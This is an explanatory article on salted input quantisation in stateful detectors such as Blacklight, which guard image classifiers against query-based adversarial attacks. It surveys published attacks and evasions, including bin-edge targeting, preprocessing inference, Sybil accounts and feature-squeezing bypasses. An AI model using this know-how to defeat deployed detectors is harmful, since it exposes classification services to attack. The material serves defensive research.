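# Salted input quantisation as a defence against attackers who learn a detector's preprocessing

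## Query-based attacks and the detectors that look for similar queries

Salted input quantisation hides the exact measurements a detector uses to recognise attacks on an image classifier. The classifier is a program, usually a neural network behind a web service, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat". The detector sits in front of it, keeps a compressed record of the pictures that users send, and raises an alarm when a new picture is too close to an old one. It rounds pixel values coarsely (quantisation) so that it can compare pictures with less computation. Before rounding, it shifts the values by secret random amounts (the salt) to keep outsiders from working out where one rounded value changes to the next. How well this secrecy protects the detector depends on what the attacker needs to find out.

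### Why an attack needs so many near-copies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a standard image-recognition network, which might correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label it as a bus after small, well-chosen changes to the pixels, even though a person would still see the same cat.

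The perturbation budget is the largest change from the original input that still counts as a successful attack. Without one, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could submit an unrelated image with a different label. If f(x) is the label of the original image x, the attacker wants an image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a distance measure and ε is the budget. Two common measures are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance and accumulates changes over the whole image. An L∞ budget of 0.05, a usual choice in this field, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 levels out of 255.

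A query-based attack searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong, using only the classifier's answers to the images the attacker sends. Attackers can use this method against a web service, where they don't have the network's weights and so can't calculate which changes will work. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 such attacks and divides them into score-based attacks, which use the classifier's confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

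The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, uses only the labels a classifier returns. It starts with a picture that already has the wrong label, a Dalmatian in their example, and moves it in small steps towards a picture of a tiger cat, keeping only the steps that leave the label as "Dalmatian". Each label gives little information, so the attack has to search along the border between the two classes by trial and error. After around 10,000 calls to the model, the picture was plainly a cat to a human but was still labelled "Dalmatian". On another standard network, ResNet-50, running the attack until it stopped improving took about 1.2 million calls per image, whereas DeepFool, an attack that uses the network's internals, needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward ones. The Boundary Attack also worked on brand and celebrity recognition models from Clarifai, a commercial service,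 though often with larger and sometimes faintly visible changes.

Since then, attacks have come to need far fewer queries. The benchmark *RoBIC* (2021) traces the number of queries per image from on the order of a million down to tens of thousands, then to a few thousand, and for two attacks to under one thousand. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, designed their attack for budgets below 100 queries.

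The queries still tend to resemble one another, for two reasons given in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). Each step from one candidate image to the next is small, and an attacker who can't see the network's internals has to sample many points close to the current candidate to choose the direction of a step. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect for eight attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average L2 distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly paired benign images.

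### The parts of a stateful detector

Many earlier detectors examined each picture by itself for signs of tampering. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods and defeated all of them. A stateful detector instead stores past queries and flags a new one that is too similar to any of them, so it catches an attacker's search while it is still under way.

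Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break the design into parts that recur in every version:

- The **feature extractor** turns the incoming picture into a compact description. This can be a list of numbers from a neural network, or a set of hashes (short codes computed from the data, which change completely when the data change at all).
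- The **query store** holds the descriptions of past queries. Its capacity is finite, so the operator has to empty it from time to time.
- The **similarity test** measures how far the new description lies from the nearest stored ones. If they are too close, the event is a collision.
- The **action** follows from a collision. The service either rejects the query, returning no label, or bans the account that sent it.

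If there is no collision, the classifier answers as usual. The detector's tolerance is how different two queries must be before it stops treating them as similar. Most of the design effort goes into the feature extractor, which largely determines what counts as different.

In the detectors that round pixels, only the detector receives the rounded image. The classifier receives the original, as Li and colleagues specify for their detector. This matters for salted rounding because it means that coarse rounding doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. But the rounding also doesn't make the classifier more robust, and an adversarial example prepared offline on a substitute model will get past the detector if it resembles nothing in the store.

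The detector and the classifier therefore work from different versions of the same picture. If a pixel value lies right beside a bin edge, where the rounded result changes, moving it one level across the edge gives the detector a different number to hash but changes the classifier's input too little to matter. An attacker who knows where the edges are can make the nearly identical queries that a query-based attack needs without the detector matching them to each other.

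### The account-based detector of 2019

The detector of Chen and colleagues extracts features with a similarity encoder, a small neural network that they trained to place pictures close together when they look alike to a person. It does no rounding. Pixel distance would have been simpler, but a slight rotation or shift changes it greatly, and using it would have required the service to keep a full copy of every user's pictures.

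For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings among that account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new query's encoding. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour images) if they arrived in random order.

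The detector fired often against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections. NES, an attack that estimates the classifier's slope from random samples, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, which is as early as a test needing 50 neighbours can fire. Both attacks still reached their goal every time. The defence was meant to make attacks expensive by requiring a new account after each detection, not to stop them outright.

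The team then attacked its own detector with "query blinding", which alters each query so that it looks unlike the others while the classifier's answer remains informative. Alterations such as brightness changes and rotations still led to at least 100 detections per successful attack. The strongest variant, which used a second neural network trained to disguise the queries, reduced this to 97 and succeeded in 76% of attempts. Chen and colleagues estimated that if the service stored the last 10,000 queries, an attacker using a single account and avoiding detection would pay about $1,500 per adversarial image, compared with $20 without the defence.

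This defence assumes that accounts are hard to get, for example because each one requires a valid credit card or phone number, and the paper states this assumption explicitly. Li and colleagues rejected it because attackers commonly run large numbers of fake accounts (Sybil accounts), each of which starts with an empty history. Li and colleagues replayed an attack that moved to a new account after every ban. The detector stopped only 6 of its 328 queries, and the attack succeeded with the other 322. A more careful attacker could avoid bans entirely by abandoning each account before it reaches 50 queries, since the detector can't raise an alarm before then. Feng and colleagues call the defence "trivially broken", and that seems right for any service where signing up is easy.

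The natural fix is to keep one store of past queries for all accounts. The 2019 design is too slow for this. Li and colleagues measured about 12 seconds per query with a million small images in the store, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Their own detector, Blacklight, makes the lookup fast enough by using hashes of rounded pixels, so it depends on quantisation.

A shared store also makes rejecting a query more sensible than banning the account. Banning achieves little if accounts are free, and it punishes an honest user severely for a false alarm, so Blacklight rejects the query and leaves the account alone. But banning does limit what an attacker can learn. Chen and colleagues had estimated that an attacker probing their encoder could learn about 5.6 bits from each account before losing it. With rejection, the attacker keeps the account and learns whether the detector judged each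 query similar to an earlier one. OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), the 2023 attack of Feng and colleagues, uses those rejections to estimate a detector's tolerance.

### Counting the errors

The true positive rate is the share of attack traffic that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest traffic that it flags. A larger tolerance raises both. The true positive rate also depends on whether one counts whole attacks or single queries. In the replay just described, the 2019 detector raised at least one alarm during every attack but flagged only 1.8% of the attack queries. Li and colleagues report the two measures separately, as attack detection rate and detection coverage, and coverage matters more for a detector that works by rejecting queries.

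Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms in operation. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 false alarms daily. Honest traffic can also contain similar images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, which are innocent but nearly identical to one another.

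The defender ultimately cares about the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a misclassified input within the perturbation and query budgets. A rate of zero means little unless the same attack succeeds without the detector. In experiments by Li and colleagues, which allowed 100,000 queries per attempt, the label-only version of NES succeeded only 1% of the time against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, so a detector had little to prevent. HSJA, a faster descendant of the Boundary Attack, succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 with about 1,200 queries, so stopping it is real evidence that a detector works.

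### What the attacker knows, and what stays secret

Any such rate also depends on how much the attacker knew at the start. Carlini and Wagner used three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters.

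Results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence provide almost no evidence of security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call defending against such an attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" and say evaluations should use adaptive attackers, who know or infer how the defence works and adjust to it.

The revealing test for a salted detector is an attacker who knows everything except the secret. Li and colleagues first tested an attacker who had to discover the detector's settings by querying, then one who was given the settings but not the salt. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers the second kind of attacker for a different detector. This attacker knows the classifier, both feature extractors and the transform, but not a fixed string of secret bits, and plans the attack by treating those bits as random draws from a few plausible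 distributions.

Granting the attacker this much follows Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except its secret is public. Designs leak, staff leave, and outsiders can often reconstruct an algorithm from its behaviour. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) explicitly bases a classifier defence on this principle, with a public algorithm and a hidden key. The 2019 detector fits the principle poorly because it hides the whole similarity encoder, and replacing that means training another one.

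Defences in this field hide three different sorts of thing, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

A **salt** is a secret random value, fixed until the detector is reset, that goes into the rounding or the hash. Picture a nurse who pins a measuring tape to the wall each morning at a height that only she knows. Two people of equal height get the same reading all day, so comparisons still work, but nobody else can tell which height tips the reading over to the next centimetre. The salt has to stay put between resets for the same reason that the tape does: if it moved after every query, the stored descriptions would no longer be comparable with new ones. (The salt in a password database is a looser relative, and usually not secret.)

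A **key** is a long-lived secret that selects one version of a preprocessing step. It is like a house key. Anyone can buy the same model of lock and take it apart, but the owner uses the same cut of key for years unless somebody loses it.

**Fresh randomness** means random choices redrawn for every query, so knowing the choices made for one query doesn't help predict those for the next. The defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds new noise to each incoming picture.

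Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Fresh randomness is legitimate as long as the defender discloses its distribution. Their example of an illegitimate secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output of a classifier, because anyone who knows roughly what the original output was can subtract it from the altered one to recover the vector. A salt is easy to replace, since the operator only has to draw a new one and empty the store. The second condition is harder to meet, because the salt stays fixed while the attacker queries the system, and whether two nearly identical pictures collide depends partly on the salt's value.

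## Why fixed pixel quantisation can be learned from outside

A quantiser without a salt applies the same bin edges to every pixel of every picture. The simplest version divides a pixel value x by the quantisation step q and drops the fraction:

Q(x) = ⌊x / q⌋

The result is the number of the bin that contains x. With q = 50, the 256 possible values of a pixel fall into six bins:

| Pixel values | Rounded result |
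|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 0 |
| 50 to 99 | 1 |
| 100 to 149 | 2 |
| 150 to 199 | 3 |
| 200 to 249 | 4 |
| 250 to 255 | 5 |

A pixel of value 120 is quantised to 2, as is every value from 100 to 149. To leave this bin, it must fall by 21 levels or rise by 30. Both moves are larger than the usual L∞ budget of about 13 levels, so an attacker who keeps to that budget can't change this pixel's quantised value. But a pixel of value 148 needs to rise by only two levels to enter the next bin. About half the values in a full bin lie within 13 levels of an edge. A 224 × 224 colour picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so the attacker can normally push tens of thousands of them into a neighbouring bin.

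Rounding can therefore hide a large change but not a small one. Changing a pixel value from 101 to 149 has no effect on the rounded picture, while changing it from 149 to 150 does.

### How a response reveals an edge

Suppose a service computes its response from the rounded picture alone. Two pictures whose pixels all fall in the same bins must then get the same response, whenever they are sent. So if two pictures get different responses, at least one pixel must be in a different bin. If the pictures differ only in one pixel, which is 149 in one and 150 in the other, the attacker has found a bin edge between those values.

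An unchanged response doesn't prove that there was no bin edge, because the response may be too coarse to show one. Labels usually are, since a picture of a tiger cat will almost always remain "tiger cat" when one pixel moves by a whole bin. An attacker who works from labels therefore needs a picture so close to the border between two classes that the smallest change to its rounded version can change the label.

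What an attacker learns about a fixed quantiser stays useful, because the same edges apply to every pixel, picture and account. Two neighbouring edges give the step q, and q gives all the other edges. The operator could change q, but few values are sensible, because a very small step makes the detector miss near-copies and a very large one makes unrelated pictures look alike. The attacker can try the plausible values one by one, so hiding q adds little protection.

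### Inferring preprocessing from a classifier's labels

Guessing and checking works in practice on other kinds of preprocessing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied services that resize, crop, compress or round a picture before classifying it. Their attacker knows nothing about the system except the final label it returns.

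Many nearby pictures become identical after preprocessing, so an attacker who doesn't know about it wastes queries on differences that never reach the classifier. In tests against a ResNet-18 network with no preprocessing, HSJA found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 3.6. When the service first shrank pictures from 1024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping one pixel from each block, the distance rose to 16.5. An attack that took the shrinking into account brought it back to 3.7. Even the weakest informed attack reached 5.8, far better than the best uninformed one. Extra queries didn't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In tests with another attack, QEBA, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed version never caught up.

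To find out which preprocessing a service uses, the attacker first finds two pictures that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels, which the paper calls an unstable pair. This takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to the border between classes that almost any further disturbance is likely to put them on the same side. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and disturbs both pictures in ways that this step would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. Otherwise, the disturbance reaches the classifier and probably changes at least one label. Repeating the test with new disturbances makes it unlikely that a wrong guess will pass by chance.

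Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on publicly hosted ImageNet models, ten for each experiment, and checked the answers against the models' published settings. The average query counts were:

| What the attacker had to identify | Queries |
|---|---|
| Any resizing, to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing, from a short list of common settings | 49 |
| Any central crop | 52 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70 |

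These query counts are small compared with the thousands that an attack itself may use, and the attacker needs to make these queries only once per service. The gap between 632 and 49 comes entirely from prior knowledge of which settings people tend to use.

The extraction experiments did not include quantisation, but it looks like an easier target than resizing. There are few plausible step sizes, and an attacker need only shift pixel values within their bins to construct a disturbance that a given quantiser would erase.

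For quantisation, the paper measured how much an attacker gains from already knowing how the pixels are rounded. Each attack had 5,000 queries per picture. The table gives the average L2 distance without that knowledge, then with it. A smaller distance means a stronger attack. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

| Rounding before the classifier | HSJA, any wrong label | HSJA, targeted | QEBA, targeted |
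|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 32.2 | 19.1 |
| 8 bits (256 values) | 5.0 → 3.9 | 45.6 → 33.9 | 26.5 → 20.6 |
| 6 bits (64 values) | 7.5 → 3.9 | 48.2 → 34.2 | 39.4 → 23.3 |
| 4 bits (16 values) | 9.7 → 3.1 | 63.7 → 39.3 | 56.4 → 28.8 |

Knowing the preprocessing helps the attacker in every cell, and generally helps more as the rounding gets coarser. At 4 bits the bins are about 17 levels wide. A detector with q = 50 rounds about three times as coarsely, so I don't expect the bin edges to matter less there.

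The paper's broader claim, that informed attacks do as well as if there were no preprocessing, doesn't quite hold for coarse rounding. At 4 bits, the targeted attacks regained much of the effectiveness they had lost to rounding, but not all of it. The untargeted attack did slightly better against 4-bit rounding (3.1) than against no rounding (3.6), probably because an attacker who knows where a rounding boundary lies can move a pixel across it by one level and change the classifier's input by 17.

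The attacker also needs the right kind of knowledge. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) presents an attack that exploits the way services shrink pictures. When Sitawarin's team adapted it to 4-bit rounding, it reached 6.4 with untargeted HSJA, about halfway between the results for an attack with no knowledge of the rounding and one that makes full use of its edges. It gave QEBA no advantage.

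### What an accept-or-reject answer does not supply

None of this applies directly to a stateful detector, because there the classifier receives the original picture, so its labels do not depend on the detector's rounding. An attacker who applied the extraction method to those labels would learn how the classifier resizes its input but nothing about the detector's bins. The only response that depends on those bins is whether the detector accepts or rejects a query.

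The attacker's difficulty with this answer comes from what it depends on, not from its small size. *SoK*, a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) of 164 attacks that work without a model's internals, sorts services by whether they return only a label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. Its example of a label-only service is a face matcher that returns "match" or "mismatch", which is a single bit, like the detector's answer.

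A classifier's label depends only on the picture, so the attacker can send the two halves of an unstable pair in either order, even a week apart, and get the same two labels. A stateful detector's answer also depends on everything in its store. If the attacker sends one half of the pair and the detector accepts it, the detector stores it and will probably reject the other half for resembling it. The order of the queries is enough to explain the different answers, so the attacker learns nothing about an edge.

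The detector also compares many hashes and rejects a query only when enough of them match, so one pixel crossing an edge usually won't change the verdict. To see the effect of a single edge, the attacker would need a picture right at the detector's similarity threshold, and knowing where the label changes from "cat" to "bus" doesn't help find one. The extraction method relies on long runs of near-identical pictures, which Chen and colleagues built stateful detection to catch. A rejected query doesn't return the label that the method needs.

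These obstacles hinder one particular method, but an attacker can still learn a fixed quantiser another way. If the rule has no salt, the attacker can run it on their own computer for each plausible q, work out which pairs of pictures would collide, and check which predictions match the detector's answers. With only a few candidates for q, a few well-chosen pairs should be enough to identify it.

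### Feature squeezing, an early detector with fixed bins

A detector based on fixed rounding existed before stateful detection, and its history shows what happens once attackers take the rounding into account. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed running the classifier on both the original picture and a simplified, or "squeezed", copy. An unaltered picture should get about the same prediction both times. An adversarial example often depends on small, precise changes that the squeezing removes, so its two predictions should differ.

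One squeezer reduces the bit depth by rounding each pixel to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With 1 bit, the only values are black and white, and the bin edge is halfway between them, at 0.5. The other squeezers smooth the picture, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

The detector compares the two lists of class probabilities by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The distance is 0 if the lists agree and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and certain of a different class for the copy. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest distance. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the honest pictures used to tune it would exceed it, then tested the detector on attacks that took no account of the defence:

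| Pictures | Detection, best bit depth alone | Detection, combined squeezers | False positive rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 86% | 8.3% |

Rounding suits MNIST because the digits are already nearly black and white. A pixel below 0.2 stays black after rounding even if an attacker adds 0.3 to it. On colour pictures, smoothing contributed more to the defence than rounding.

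Xu and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knew the rounding threshold could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey square, but the 1-bit copy could be any black-and-white picture the attacker liked. They pointed out that their detector would catch this, since the classifier would give very different outputs for the grey square and the copy, and they advised against using rounding on its own.

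He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then gave the attacker full knowledge of both the classifier and the squeezing. The attack succeeded on every picture in both tests, though rounding forced the attacker to make changes roughly three to four times as large. The average L2 distance rose from 1.38 to 3.86 with 1-bit rounding on MNIST, and from 0.214 to 0.945 with 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10.

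The detector that combined rounding and median smoothing did no better. On CIFAR-10 the attack beat it at an average distance of 0.601, which is under three levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. Predictions agreed more closely across the squeezed copies of these adversarial examples than across those of the untouched originals.

Xu's team had a fair reply for MNIST. The attack had targeted a threshold of 0.3076 from an early version of their detector, but the final version used 0.0029. When they reran the attack against the stricter threshold and their own classifier, untargeted success fell from 100% to 68%. Many of the successful images were also barely legible as digits. When the change to any pixel was capped at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, only 1% of attempts succeeded.

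That reply doesn't rescue the detector on colour pictures. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) kept the published thresholds and used standard attacks without adapting them to the squeezing. They only turned up the settings, so that the classifier would be more confident in its mistake or the pixels could change further. On CIFAR-10, one of these attacks succeeded on all the test pictures without changing any pixel value by more than 0.07, or about 18 levels. The same attack also succeeded on all the MNIST test pictures, but only by allowing changes of 0.9, which visibly wrecked the digits.

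All these attackers had the classifier's weights, so the results don't measure how quickly an outsider could discover the rounding. They show that fixed rounding gives little protection once an attacker knows about it, at least on colour images.

Xu and colleagues also drew the 1-bit cutoff at random from around 0.5. The success rate of untargeted attacks on MNIST fell from 68% to 17%, with no limit on the size of the changes to the images. The attacker then raised it to 46.5% without finding out the actual cutoff, by preparing for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, though this took even larger changes.

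### Coping with preprocessing without identifying it

The same approach works on a larger scale. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies photographs altered to stop a recognition system from matching a person's face. Such a system uses a face detector to find and crop the face, resizes the crop, and then runs the recognition network. The experiments gave the attacker the exact recognition network but varied the preprocessing across seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

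A mismatch in cropping could sharply reduce an attack's success rate. Photographs that the LowKey method had prepared for the crops of the detector Centerface succeeded every time when the system used Centerface, but 22% of the time when it used OpenCV's detector. A mismatch in the resizing method made no difference to the success rate, because all four resizing methods left the attacker's changes nearly intact. Keeping the choice of resizing method secret would therefore not help defend the system.

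Croft and colleagues then had the attack optimise each photograph against nine preprocessing variants together, five crops and four resizings. LowKey photographs prepared only for the MTCNN detector had succeeded 66% of the time against a system using OpenCV's detector, and preparing them for all nine variants raised this to 90%. The changes became less effective against MTCNN, but the success rate there stayed at 100%. The attacker sent no queries to find out which detector the system used. However, the variants came from the same software library as the systems under test, which helped the attacker by giving them a known set of options to prepare for.

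Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need a list of likely preprocessing steps. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) built ECLIPSE, an attack that blurs its changes into broad patches, which JPEG compression tends to preserve. After compression, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label had fallen by less than 0.3 for 89% of ECLIPSE's adversarial examples, compared with 27% for the next best attack. Compression still weakened the attack, leaving only 19% of the examples almost unaffected.

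Even if a detector hides its ordinary quantisation step q, an attacker could choose queries whose pixels cross bin edges under every plausible q. A salt is meant to give the defender what it needs against this attack, which is far more variants of the quantiser than anyone can prepare for, differing in which small pixel changes affect their output.

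## How a salt moves the bin edges: the Blacklight detector

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, gives every position in a picture its own secret bin edges. It adds a random number to each pixel value before rounding, and reuses the same number at that position in every later picture. Near-copies still round mostly alike, but an outsider who knows the quantisation step q cannot tell which values lie next to an edge.

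### One salt value for every pixel value

The rounding rule is

Q(x, s) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋

where x is a pixel value and s is the salt at that position. "Mod 255" means that a sum of 255 or more wraps round and starts again from 0. Blacklight uses q = 50.

Take the pixel of value 120 again, and suppose its salt is 37. The sum is 157, so the rounded result is 3. The pixel leaves its bin if it falls to 112 or rises to 163. Without the salt, it would have had to reach 99 or 150. All the bins at this position have moved in the same way:

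| Pixel values | After adding 37 and wrapping | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 37 to 49 | 0 |
| 13 to 62 | 50 to 99 | 1 |
| 63 to 112 | 100 to 149 | 2 |
| 113 to 162 | 150 to 199 | 3 |
| 163 to 212 | 200 to 249 | 4 |
| 213 to 217 | 250 to 254 | 5 |
| 218 to 255 | 0 to 37 | 0 |

Because of the wrapping, the darkest and brightest values here share a result, but this does little harm, since near-copies rarely differ by that much. Using 255 instead of 256 also gives pure black (0) and pure white (255) the same result under every salt, and leaves one bin only five levels wide.

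Li and colleagues define the salt as a random image with the same dimensions as the query. Li's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, has a fuller account of Blacklight and gives the same definition. Each colour value of each pixel therefore has its own salt, which makes 3,072 salts for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 150,000 for a 224 × 224 photograph. A single salt for the whole picture would be much weaker, because an attacker could try all 255 possible values, much as they could try the plausible values of q. With separate salts, an attacker who finds an edge at one position learns nothing about the position beside it.

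### From rounded pixels to a fingerprint

Blacklight puts the rounded values in one row and slides a window of w values along it, normally moving one value at a time. A row of n values gives n − w + 1 windows. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so w = 20 gives 3,053 windows, and nearly every pixel value belongs to 20 of them.

Blacklight then hashes each window together with a second secret salt, using SHA-3, a standard one-way hash function. Changing even one rounded value in the window produces an unrelated hash.

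Blacklight keeps the 50 numerically largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Hash values behave like random numbers, so this selects an arbitrary but repeatable sample of the windows. A near-copy has mostly the same hashes, so its 50 largest are mostly the same too. If Blacklight drew 50 windows at random each time, two identical CIFAR-10 pictures would share fewer than one window on average.

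A query collides with a stored one if their fingerprints share more than 25 hashes. To find such matches quickly, Blacklight keeps an index from each hash to the queries that contain it, so the time per query hardly grows with the size of the store. With a million CIFAR-10 fingerprints stored, a check took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor. Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes.

The settings must balance catching near-copies against wrongly flagging honest users. Li and colleagues found that the share of attack queries detected rose quickly as q went from 1 to 50, then levelled off for most attacks. As q approached 100, false positives rose above 0.1%. A longer window makes the fingerprint more sensitive to small differences, which reduces false positives but misses more attack queries. They recommend the shortest window that keeps false positives acceptable. They used w = 20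 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but w = 50 for ImageNet, because its images are larger, and for MNIST, because its large black backgrounds look alike.

The operator empties the fingerprint store every day or two, which is the natural time to draw new salts. The 2022 paper describes a reset as clearing the fingerprints and does not mention renewing the pixel salts. If the operator kept the old salts, an attacker could keep using whatever they had learned before the reset.

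### What the pixel salt and the hash salt each hide

The first version of Blacklight, from 2020, rounded pixels on a fixed grid and salted only the hashes. The two salts protect different steps.

Without either salt, an attacker could compute all 3,053 hashes of a CIFAR-10 picture, see which 50 were largest and disturb only 25 of the corresponding windows, under 1% of the total. With a secret hash salt, the attacker can't predict which windows will enter the fingerprint and has to disturb about half of them all.

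But the hash salt does not affect whether a given change disturbs a window, because the rounding comes first. On a fixed grid, anyone can work out that moving a pixel from 149 to 150 alters all 20 windows that contain it. If pixel values are evenly spread, the value nearest a bin edge among any 20 is usually only a level or two away from that edge. An attacker could therefore disturb most windows by changing about one value in 20 by a level or two, which would barely affect the classifier.

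The pixel salt blocks this shortcut by hiding which of the 20 values is close to a bin edge. It also provides much of the same protection as the hash salt, since an attacker who can't compute the rounded values can't compute their hashes either. The hash salt still helps if the pixel salt leaks.

### How often a small change crosses an unknown edge

Suppose the operator draws each salt uniformly at random. The next edge above a pixel value is then equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or any other number of levels away, up to q. A rise of d levels crosses it if the distance is d or less, which has probability

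P(cross) = d / q, for d ≤ q

and the same holds for a fall. With q = 50, a change of two levels crosses an edge 4% of the time.

A window keeps its hash only if none of its w values crosses an edge. The salts are independent, so if every value in the window changes by d levels, the probabilities multiply:

P(window survives) = (1 − d/q)^w

| Change to every pixel value | Windows surviving, w = 20 | Windows surviving, w = 50 |
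|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 67% | 36% |
| 2 levels | 44% | 13% |
| 5 levels | 12% | 0.5% |
| 13 levels | 0.2% | practically none |

These figures are slightly too high for Blacklight itself because its narrow sixth bin adds an edge. Counting that edge lowers the 44% to 38% and the 12% to 8%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the detector's tolerance. If half the windows of a picture survive, about half of its 50 fingerprint hashes should too, which puts the pair at the matching threshold. This happens when pixel values change by about 1.7 levels on average for w = 20, and by about 0.7 for w = 50. Both are far below the usual L∞ budget of 13 levels, so Blacklight recognises nearly identical queries but can miss ones that still look the same to a person.

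The salt does not affect that limit. On a fixed grid, a rise of d levels pushes the top d of the 50 values in a full bin across its upper edge, which is d/50 of the pixels in that bin if all values are equally common. With a salt, the position of the edge is random instead of the pixel value, but the fraction is the same. The salt therefore prevents an attacker from aiming at edges but does not change how many of them random noise crosses.

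The salt even makes noise more effective on some pictures, such as handwritten digits, which consist mostly of black pixels. On a fixed grid, a black pixel is 50 levels from the nearest edge, so an attacker limited to 13 levels can't move it into another bin. With a random salt, raising the pixel by 13 levels moves it into another bin 26% of the time.

### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

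Li and colleagues ran eight attacks against classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They made 1,000 attempts per attack on each classifier, or 500 on ImageNet. Each attempt aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and could use up to 100,000 queries. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Attack | Answers it uses | Success without Blacklight | Queries answered before first detection | Attack queries detected |
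|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | Scores | 99% | 2 | 99.4% |
| ECO | Scores | 93% | 2 | 99.6% |
| NES, label-only | Labels | 20% | 2 | 98.2% |
| Boundary | Labels | 74% | 42 | 95.1% |
| HSJA | Labels | 99% | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | Labels | 100% | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | Labels | 100% | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | Labels | 100% | 8 | 99.1% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded on any of the four classifiers.

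The Boundary Attack was the hardest to detect. On the three datasets of smaller images, Blacklight caught only about 64% of its queries. At that rate, about 36,000 of 100,000 queries would have received an answer, and on CIFAR-10 the attack normally needs only about 6,000. Yet it never succeeded, even with a million queries, probably because most of the answers came too early in the search, when its steps are long enough to pass, and Blacklight rejected the short steps it needs to finish.

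Blacklight also detected every attempt using Sparse-RS, an attack that looks for one small patch that fools the classifier on many pictures, and flagged at least 97.6% of the queries. A version for text, which rounds the numbers that represent words, stopped three attacks on a film-review classifier and had a false positive rate of 0.49%.

The fingerprint performed strongly, but these results provide little evidence about the salt's effect. None of the attacks targeted bin edges, so by the argument above they should have fared about the same against a fixed grid.

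False positives stayed below 0.1% on all four standard collections. The team then looked for honest traffic that might resemble an attack:

| Honest pictures | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million ImageNet pictures, store never emptied | 0.37% |
| Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 search words | 0.37% on average, 1.01% at worst |
| About 550,000 frames from YouTube videos of faces | 1.74% |

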